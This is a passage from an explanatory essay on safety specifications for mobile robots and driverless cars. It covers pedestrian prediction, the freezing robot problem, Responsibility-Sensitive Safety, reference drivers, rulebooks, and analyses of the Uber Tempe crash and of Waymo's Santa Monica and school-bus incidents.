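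The United States has its own series of safety standards for mobile robots, and it too is for industry. The third part, on the duties of companies that use the robots, completed the series in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, the binding rules for most robots will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaces a directive from 2006 and, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, applies from 20 January 2027.

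The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed and guarded zone or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person elsewhere receive information from it and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The instructions must describe the areas where the machine is meant to travel and work, and its danger zones. The manufacturer of the medicine robot therefore has to decide in advance whether the robot may enter a crowded waiting room.

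The Regulation excludes driverless cars, because motor vehicles have their own rules, and many household appliances, which fall under the rules for electrical products. It sets no numerical limit on how hard the machines it covers may bump into someone. Manufacturers usually demonstrate compliance by following a European standard that the EU has recognised for the purpose. The maker of a hospital cart would therefore still have to justify its choice of speed, bumper and distance for the patients the cart is expected to meet.

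## Prediction of people and the freezing robot problem

Whether the medicine robot will hit a visitor two seconds from now depends on where the visitor will be, which no sensor can measure. Every specification about future collisions therefore relies on a model of how people move, even one as simple as passive safety's assumption that nobody exceeds a top speed V. The same trajectory can be safe under one model and unsafe under another.

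### Four models of a walking person

A worst-case model assumes that a person may move in any direction at any speed up to a maximum V, so after t seconds the person may be anywhere within a distance Vt. Suppose a visitor who can walk at 1.6 m/s stands in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide. Each wall is 2 m away, so after 1.25 s the visitor could be anywhere across the corridor. If the robot keeps close to one wall, and it and the visitor are each 0.5 m wide, the visitor could block it after only 0.8 s. The robot covers only 1.2 m in that time at full speed. This model supports guarantees that the robot will be at rest before any contact, but the robot can almost never use it to plan a route past someone several metres ahead.

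A constant-velocity model, at the other extreme, predicts that after time t a person will be at a single point, p₀ + vt, where p₀ is their present position and v their present velocity. It fails whenever someone turns or stops, but it is hard to beat because most people in a corridor keep walking for the next few seconds. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* that it has matched far more elaborate learned models on standard benchmarks.

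Neither model includes people's reactions to each other. Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár added these in 1995 with the social force model, which treats a pedestrian as a particle that a goal attracts and other people repel. In a simple form, the pedestrian's acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ A · exp(−dⱼ/B) · nⱼ

The first term pulls the velocity v back towards the preferred speed v₀ in the goal's direction e, over about τ. The sum adds a push away from each nearby person or wall j. Here dⱼ is the distance to j, nⱼ points away from j, and A and B set the push's strength and range. With A = 7 m/s² and B = 0.3 m, the push is a barely noticeable 0.25 m/s² at 1 m and 1.3 m/s² at half a metre.

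Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, argue that hand-made functions of distance capture only simple interactions and generalise poorly to complex crowds. They instead model the movements of everyone in the crowd jointly. Learned predictors of this kind can give probabilities for several possible futures, for example that a visitor will probably go straight on but may turn into the lift. Their weakness is their training data, which mostly show healthy pedestrians on streets with no robot present.

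### A limit on the probability of collision

Once a model gives probabilities, a designer can require that a collision be unlikely instead of impossible. This is a chance constraint:

P(|p(t) − o(t)| ≤ r at some time t during the plan) ≤ δ

Here p is the robot's position, o is the person's, r is the distance between their centres at which they touch, and δ is the largest probability of collision that the designer accepts.

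Suppose a visitor is walking down the middle of the 4 m corridor and the robot will pass in two seconds. The visitor's predicted sideways position at that moment has a standard deviation of 0.6 m. If the robot hugs the wall, it will touch the visitor only if the visitor strays at least 1.25 m towards it, which has a probability of about 2%. This is the lowest risk the robot can achieve without stopping, so it may pass if δ is 5% but has to wait if δ is 1%.

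At a 2% risk per visitor, a robot that passed 200 visitors a day would hit about four of them. That doesn't happen in practice because visitors who drift towards a robot usually notice it and correct their course. The calculation leaves this out, so the designer must choose between a δ that looks reckless and one that rarely lets the robot move.

The collision probability also comes from the model, so an overconfident model can lead the robot to accept dangerous plans. A robot may keep its calculated collision probability at or below 1% and still hit people far more often.

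### The freezing argument

A robot that waits whenever its calculations look bad may never get through a crowd. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes this as the freezing robot problem: beyond a certain level of complexity, the planner decides that every path forward is unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause explained the cause in 2010. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reprint the core of the argument, which begins with three premises:

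1. The planner predicts people's movements without considering how the robot's own movement will affect them.
2. It picks the path with the lowest expected cost, and a likely collision makes a path very costly.
3. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each person's position becomes.

In a dense crowd, the areas where people might be soon cover the whole floor. Every path then looks dangerous and the robot freezes.

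The third premise seems to be the culprit, and several researchers tried to fix it with better models of individual pedestrians, or by letting the planner assume that it would get new measurements along the way. Trautman and Krause showed that this can't be enough. A planner that knew the future could choose the best path for each possible future, so no real planner can have a lower expected cost:

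E[min J(path, future)] ≤ min E[J(path, future)]

In the inequality E[min J] ≤ min E[J], J is the cost of a path, E is the average over possible futures, and "min" selects the lowest-cost path. Better prediction can lower the right-hand side towards the left-hand side but never below it, and in a dense crowd the left-hand side is already too high.

For example, suppose four people walk abreast towards the medicine robot in the 4 m corridor. Each is 0.5 m wide, so 2 m of floor remains, divided into five gaps of 40 cm. The robot is also 0.5 m wide, so it would find no way through even if it knew their paths to the centimetre. Yet a person coming the other way would hardly slow down, because the four would shuffle sideways. If the one nearest the wall moved 20 cm and the others moved less, a gap of 60 cm would open.

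"Perfect prediction" in this argument means exact knowledge of where each person would walk if the robot had no effect on anyone. A prediction that included people's reactions to the robot would show them opening a gap for it. So the first premise is the one to give up, at least in crowds that would otherwise leave no gap. In a quiet corridor, where there is already room, better predictions of individuals can still help.

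### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted everyone's movements jointly, with each party making some room for the others. They rejected the simplest way to include people's reactions, which is to assume that people will give way to whatever the robot does. Under that assumption, the robot would plan as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous.

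Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over paths through the room. Measurements of where someone has been narrow the distribution, and the software treats the person's goal as one more measurement at the end of the path. It then multiplies the separate predictions together, along with a factor ψ that makes near-collisions improbable:

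p(all paths | data) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(robot's path | data) · p(person 1's path | data) · … · p(person n's path | data)

Z scales the total probability to 1. ψ is itself a product, with one term for every pair and every time step:

1 − α · exp(−d/(2h²))

where d is the distance between the two, α is the strength of the effect and h sets its range. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5, the term is 0.01 when d is zero, 0.87 at 1 m and 0.98 at 2 m. A set of paths in which two people would walk through each other therefore becomes very unlikely, while paths that stay well apart keep nearly their original probability.

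To navigate, the software looks for the most probable set of paths for everyone, including the robot. The robot takes the first step of its own path, and the software repeats the calculation with new sensor measurements. The robot therefore does what the model predicts a member of the crowd would do in its place.

This method makes avoiding people part of an objective rather than a constraint, so no term in the formula forbids a close pass if everything else makes it probable. Trautman, Ma and colleagues also acknowledge in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that the method relies on the predictions being correct, which they presumably aren't.

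### 488 runs through a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime over about three months. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a drinks fountain, in a 20 m² area with 5 to 30 people. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Diners hardly noticed the first version of the robot in busy periods, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

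They compared five ways of driving the robot. The first planner predicted each person's movement separately, the second used interacting Gaussian processes, and the third added goals learned from where diners tended to linger to the second's method. The fourth, a reactive planner, drove straight ahead at up to 0.3 m/s and discarded any speed with too high a probability of collision over the next half second, which amounts to a chance constraint. In the fifth, six people took turns driving the robot by remote control.

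An operator walked near the robot. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, the operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% |
| Joint predictions | 89 | 28% |
| Joint predictions with learned goals | 108 | 19% |

The planner with separate predictions found no safe way through the middle, so it crept along the walls rather than simply standing still, which needed more precision than the robot had. The reactive planner was never unsafe, but it stopped making progress when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The best joint planner was nearly as fast as the human operators at most densities. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners consistently failed.

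The threefold difference in safety between the first and last rows overstates the benefit of joint prediction, because the planners ran in crowds of different densities. About 46% of the runs with separate predictions fell into the four densest bands, compared with 19% for the best joint planner. If the joint planner had kept its failure rate in each band but run in the other planner's mix of densities, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. That is still half the rate of the planner with separate predictions, though the joint planner had only a handful of runs in the densest crowds.

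Later planners have improved on this but still fall short of people. Trautman and Patel took a recording of a busy pedestrian area, removed one person at a time, and had software make that person's trip among the others. No two real pedestrians in the recording came closer than 21 cm. The best of the new planners came closer than that in 5% of 181 runs, a planner trained by reinforcement learning in 17%, and a version of the widely used dynamic window method in 24%. The trained planner had avoided every collision in its designers' simulation, where the people were too accommodating. A recording has the opposite fault, because the people in it can't make room for the robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports better results from reinforcement learning than from earlier methods in both simulated and real crowds.

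### Five predictors in a small room

Stratton and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to test whether better prediction improves robot navigation. They analysed data from 80 people, who worked in pairs in a 3.5 m by 3.5 m area. The pairs built towers of blocks at small tables around the edge while a robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 m/s. Half the people worked in Michigan with a slim 24.5 kg robot, and half in Toulouse with a 227 kg one. Each pair did five trials, all with the same controller. Four trials each used a different predictor, and in the other the robot ignored people completely. The table gives the average distance between people's predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds for each of the four predictors.

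| Predictor | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---:|---:|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Learned from recordings of pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| People and robot cooperate equally | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The simple constant-velocity model had the smallest prediction error at both sites. But when the error was lower, the people and the robot together reached fewer goals per second, although people walked more smoothly. The robot that ignored everyone reached the most goals, because people had to do all the avoiding.

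One reason is that an average distance doesn't show what kind of error was made. If a visitor walks at 1.2 m/s, predictions of 1.0 and 1.4 m/s are equally wrong. The first may lead the robot to pull out in front of the visitor, while the second only makes it wait a little longer.

The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that people cooperate. Stratton and colleagues measured how much the robot and the people each changed course to avoid an impending collision. A negative score meant moving further into the collision. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. Participants may have yielded more to the larger robot in Toulouse, but the sites differed in other ways. In Michigan, people often reached around the small robot to place a block, and it got stuck beside their tables.

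These results show that the remedy for freezing depends on how much room people give a particular robot in a particular place. They don't refute the cafeteria study, where the robot crossed an open floor. The learned predictor performed better than the one that assumed equal cooperation, perhaps because its training data included pedestrians who don't cooperate. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, so no predictor was tested with poor sensors.

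### Who has to step aside

One objection to joint prediction is that a robot counting on people to make room gives them part of its work, even though they didn't order the medicine it is delivering and some of them can't easily move. Stratton and colleagues found evidence of a trade-off between the robot's efficiency and people's. People walked faster when the robot took longer paths, and in Toulouse they took less direct paths when it drove faster.

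A defender can reply that pedestrians ask the same of each other all day, and that a joint model has the robot give way too. But the designer's settings determine how they share the effort. Suppose the robot and a visitor need another 60 cm between them, and the model treats their sideways movements as normally distributed with standard deviations σᵣ and σᵥ. In the most probable solution, the visitor's share of the 60 cm is

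σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σᵣ²)

If the model's standard deviation is 0.4 m for the visitor and 0.2 m for the robot, the visitor moves 48 cm and the robot 12 cm. If the designer swaps the two values, the robot moves 48 cm. A visitor's value learned from students in a cafeteria would be wrong for a patient on crutches, whose standard deviation should be close to zero, and the robot would have to recognise the crutches to use the lower value.

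A designer can also add a safety filter, so that the robot plans as if people will make room but brakes if they don't. This protects the patient on crutches even when the prediction is wrong. But in a crowd, the filter brings back much of the freezing. At one person per square metre, the medicine robot might pass between two people with half a metre to each. At that distance, the passive safety rule would limit it to about 0.14 m/s, given the brakes and reaction time assumed earlier.

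### Playing chicken with a robot

The opposite danger is that people will stop making room once they know the robot always yields. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but neither wants a collision. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, who might not stop, but they can step out in front of a driverless car whenever they like because it avoids risks. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, he foresees that cities may become friendlier to pedestrians and that people may hesitate to buy cars that get stuck in town.

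A short calculation shows what drives the result. Let T be a visitor's loss from waiting, C the loss from being hit, and p the probability that the robot won't yield. Going first pays whenever

pC < T

If the robot always yields, a visitor always does better by going first. In a busy enough corridor, a stream of visitors who do this could hold up the robot indefinitely. If visitors regard a collision as 10,000 times as bad as a short wait, the robot would have to refuse to yield in more than one in 10,000 encounters to make them wait.

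*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) analyses a longer version of the game. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point on a grid, and on every turn each chooses to advance one square or two. Both lose a little for each turn they take and a lot if they collide. Working backwards from the crossing point gives the best choice at every position. If position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies for both always leave some chance of a collision. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) concludes that driverless vehicles may need to maintain a credible threat of hitting people or imposing some smaller penalty on them.

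A hospital could never accept a robot that deliberately risks hitting patients, and it probably doesn't need one. The players in this model can't steer, stop completely or speak. A real robot can ask people to let it through, and staff can agree to give it priority on urgent errands. Many people also wait out of politeness, which the model omits. The argument does show that people may act differently around robots as they learn how robots behave, so predictions based on a robot's first month may be wrong a year later.

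### The Uber collision in Tempe

Wrong predictions about people can also be fatal. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

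| Before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
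| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost track of her direction. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still.

A correct classification might not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside marked crossings, although it could extrapolate their paths from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, Uber used a rule about where people should cross to predict where they would cross. A constant-velocity model with an unbroken record of her positions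 would probably have done better.

Uber had also designed the software to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. By then its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 63 km/h. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it had been about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even within Uber's limits on braking.

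The NTSB instead identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

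Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. The company ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. In that simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

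## Safety as responsible behaviour: right of way and the careful driver

The NTSB's list of factors that contributed to the Tempe collision includes the pedestrian's decision to cross there. Courts and insurers similarly ask who behaved wrongly in an accident. Some engineers have turned that question into a specification, under which a robot is safe if it is never to blame for an accident.

Passive safety is a simple version of this idea, in which the moving party is at fault. It can't work on a motorway, where a car in the middle lane cannot stop before a neighbouring car swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, note that a car could avoid that situation only by staying in the car park. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires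 people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

### Five rules and a following distance

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would accept:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone fails to give it.
4. Take care where your view is blocked.
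5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

Under the first rule, the rear car must keep enough distance to stop even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up at that moment, takes some time to respond, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers:

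d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_f is the hardest it expects the front car to brake.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. For two cars driving at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the formula gives 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 m. The familiar advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead gives 28 m.

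Once the gap is too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least b_r until the gap is safe again. A car that always does this can't hit the one in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used.

RSS defines a similar sideways gap, and two cars are in danger only when both gaps are too small. Each car works out its limits for one neighbour at a time and obeys the strictest. The limits don't contradict each other, partly because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a car behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules.

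The last rule requires a car to avoid a collision if it safely can, even when someone else is in the wrong. If a neighbouring vehicle drifts into its lane, the car has to brake or swerve, as long as this doesn't endanger a third party. A green light gives the car priority, but it must still stop for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has room to.

### Pedestrians and hidden children

RSS uses the same method for pedestrians with different numbers, and priority depends on the place. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may proceed as though they will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake, but if there is not enough room, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

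In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian responds within half a second and speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s². Someone standing in the street then needs 50 cm of space in every direction. By this measure, with the brakes and reaction time assumed earlier, the medicine robot could approach a standing visitor at full speed until it was 1.55 m away. Passive safety requires almost 3 m because it doesn't rely on the visitor stopping too. For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m, although its stated parameters produce only about 5 m.

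Where the view is blocked, a car must allow for a road user in any hidden spot, moving at any reasonable speed. If that speed had no limit, the car could never pull out from behind a building, since a faster vehicle might always be coming. The designer sets the limits according to the place and who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a child behind a parked car won't jump into the road. Under that assumption, the car is blameless if it hits a child who does. Passive orientation safety implied the same for the child behind the linen trolley.

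### IEEE 2846

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE adopted part of this approach in IEEE 2846, a standard for automated vehicles. The standard lists assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must include. For example, a model for following another car needs an assumption about how hard that car might brake, and a model for passing a parked van needs one about how fast a hidden pedestrian might emerge.

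The standard sets no values and doesn't require anyone to use RSS. Two companies can therefore both conform even if one assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and the other assumes 9 m/s². The standard gives a regulator a list of questions to ask both companies, but it is voluntary, so the regulator would need some other power to demand answers.

### Objections to a definition based on blame

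The most technical objection is that what counts as safe depends largely on the chosen parameter values. The table shows how changing one value in the earlier example affects the following distance at 50 km/h.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---:|
| None | 23 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 14 m |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond instead of 0.5 | 34 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 35 m |

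Whether a car 20 m behind another counts as responsible or reckless therefore depends on the values its designer chose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to set the values. They also warn that very cautious values would make normal traffic impossible. Other researchers have used recorded human driving to calibrate the model, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites a study of this kind. Recordings are a reasonable starting point, but many people follow other cars too closely.

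A deeper objection is that blame is a legal and moral question, which a formula can't settle. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as only one interpretation of the duty of care, and they want it to agree with human judgement. Their best argument is the practical one that an engineer has to decide what the car will do before an accident, while a court reaches its verdict afterwards.

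A court's ruling could still differ from the formula's result. In one of the paper's examples, a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it has no room to swerve and hits the stopped vehicle. Under RSS, the following car isn't responsible, because it was allowed to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke a rule but wasn't part of the collision, so no one is clearly to blame under the model, though a court could hold that driver liable.

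A robot can also be involved in a serious accident without being at fault. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to Waymo's crash report (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The same month in Los Angeles, a car hit a woman pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to the company (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

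If these accounts are right, the Waymo cars could have done little about either crash, and a specification that excuses them seems fair. It would be less fair to excuse a car that braked at 7 m/s² for every plastic bag. But with b_f set to 8 m/s², that car would be blameless each time someone ran into the back of it, even if this happened every week, and the problem would show up only in its crash rate.

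### Comparison with a careful human

A regulator can avoid defining blame by asking whether a careful human driver would have prevented the accident. Engineers make this question precise with a reference driver, a model of how quickly a careful driver notices a danger and how hard they brake.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, defines a reference driver. When another vehicle cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking, and 0.6 s more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 20 km/h slower, the driver needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid a collision, so a collision would count as preventable if the vehicle cut in 12 m ahead but not 8 m ahead.

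Waymo has its own reference driver, a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. In 2022 the company tested the model in simulations of 16 fatal crashes in Arizona, putting it in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 10 of the crashes (62.5%), and Waymo's software prevented 12 (75%).

The legal status of these comparisons varies:

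- **UN Regulation No. 157** has been in force since January 2021. It requires the system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.
- **A broader UN regulation on automated driving** was still a draft in January 2026, when a UN working party approved it and sent it on for a vote in June. The earlier regulation took seven months to enter into force after its adoption, so on a similar timetable this one would not apply before 2027.
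- **Britain's Automated Vehicles Act** became law in May 2024. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's target for bringing the whole Act into force is the second half of 2027.

The British standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. It also resembles the offence of careless driving, which British courts have long applied to human drivers.

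However, a reference driver can set too low a standard for a machine. A driverless car can look in all directions at once and may respond in a fraction of the time that the UN model allows. Judging it by human reaction times excuses collisions that it could have avoided. Whoever makes the comparison must also decide how fast the careful driver was going when the danger appeared.

### The Santa Monica collision

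That starting point matters in a collision near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 27 km/h and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

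KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car detected the child as soon as she emerged. In a blog post, the company said the car was travelling at under 10 km/h when it hit her. It said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. If both braked at 8 m/s², the difference in speed means the car started braking about a quarter of a second sooner. This is good evidence that the car braked well once the child appeared, although Waymo produced both the model and the comparison.

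But the model driver was also going 27 km/h when the girl appeared. That was well below the 40 km/h speed limit there, although a stretch with a 24 km/h limit had ended only 12 m earlier. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a lower speed. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the distance in which the car slowed from 27 to 10 km/h would have been enough to stop it from up to about 25 km/h (√(27² − 10²)). At 24 km/h, the car would therefore have stopped short of the girl if she had appeared at the same distance. With the same braking and Waymo's model reactions, an attentive human who had slowed to 19 km/h would have stopped too.

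The verdict depends on whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. Many would have, because children get out of those cars. The version of RSS that assumes a hidden child won't run out would not have required the car to slow down, but a designer could set a different assumption for streets near schools.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is asking the same question. On 28 January it opened an inquiry into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Its reasons include the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. The inquiry also covers what the car did after the impact, which has been an issue since the Cruise accident. In this case the car stopped almost immediately, and moved to the kerb only after a remote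 worker had called the emergency services and then directed it there.

NHTSA had announced no outcome of the inquiry by 9 November 2026, when Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned it again. The NTSB has not published a probable cause either.

### Stopped school buses

Autonomous cars can fail to follow even a clear rule. In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus stops and shows its signals, and they must stay stopped. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in autumn 2025. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving at the times when students were getting on and off, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, which Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA. In one case, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still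 in the road, according to the district's letter as quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars also had an instruction not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. The two instructions had worked together until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to make room. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took precedence. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 cars, and in December it filed a recall. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

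NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car apparently had the right rule and gave it the right priority, but it acted on wrong information. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a comparison with typical drivers might have excused the Waymo, although a careful driver would have waited.

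On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

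Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. Even if incidents had fallen from ten a month to 2.5, most would still have come after the fix. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The query isn't a finding that the fix failed, but it does show that some incidents occurred after Waymo corrected the fault it had identified.

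### When rules conflict

Waymo's first school-bus fault involved two sensible rules that required opposite actions. Drivers often face such conflicts. Suppose a driver catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid line down the middle. The driver can stay in the lane and squeeze past, cross the line to leave enough room, or follow the cyclist until the line ends.

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, proposed that designers rank such rules explicitly in what they called a rulebook. Every possible trajectory gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero meaning that it doesn't. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does.

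The table gives invented scores for the cyclist example, assuming that the oncoming lane is clear and that a car should leave the cyclist 1.5 m.

| Option | Room missing | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Squeeze past | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 0.8 m | 0 s |
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 m | 60 s |

If leaving the cyclist room ranks first, not crossing the solid line second and avoiding delay third, the car stays behind the cyclist. If avoiding delay ranks above not crossing the line, the car crosses it to pass. But it would then also cross the line to save a single second, because in a strict ranking even the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one.

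A designer can soften a rule about delays by counting only those longer than 30 seconds. Britain's Highway Code similarly includes an exception in its rule against crossing a solid line, which lets a driver cross to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear.

The ranking doesn't have to be complete. A designer can leave two rules unranked if people disagree about which matters more, and a country can later set its own order. Some trajectories then can't be compared, and the software needs another way to choose between them. The main advantage over a single weighted sum of penalties is that a regulator can read the order and object to it before an accident.

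A hospital could give the medicine robot a short list of rules, ranked by priority: avoid collisions, make way for emergency beds, stay out of patients' rooms, and deliver on time. If a team came running with a bed down a narrow corridor, the robot would back into the nearest patient's room. If the second and third rules were swapped, it would stay in the corridor and block the bed. The first order seems better in this case, but a patient in isolation with a weak immune system might reasonably want an exception.

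## Comfort, legibility and social norms

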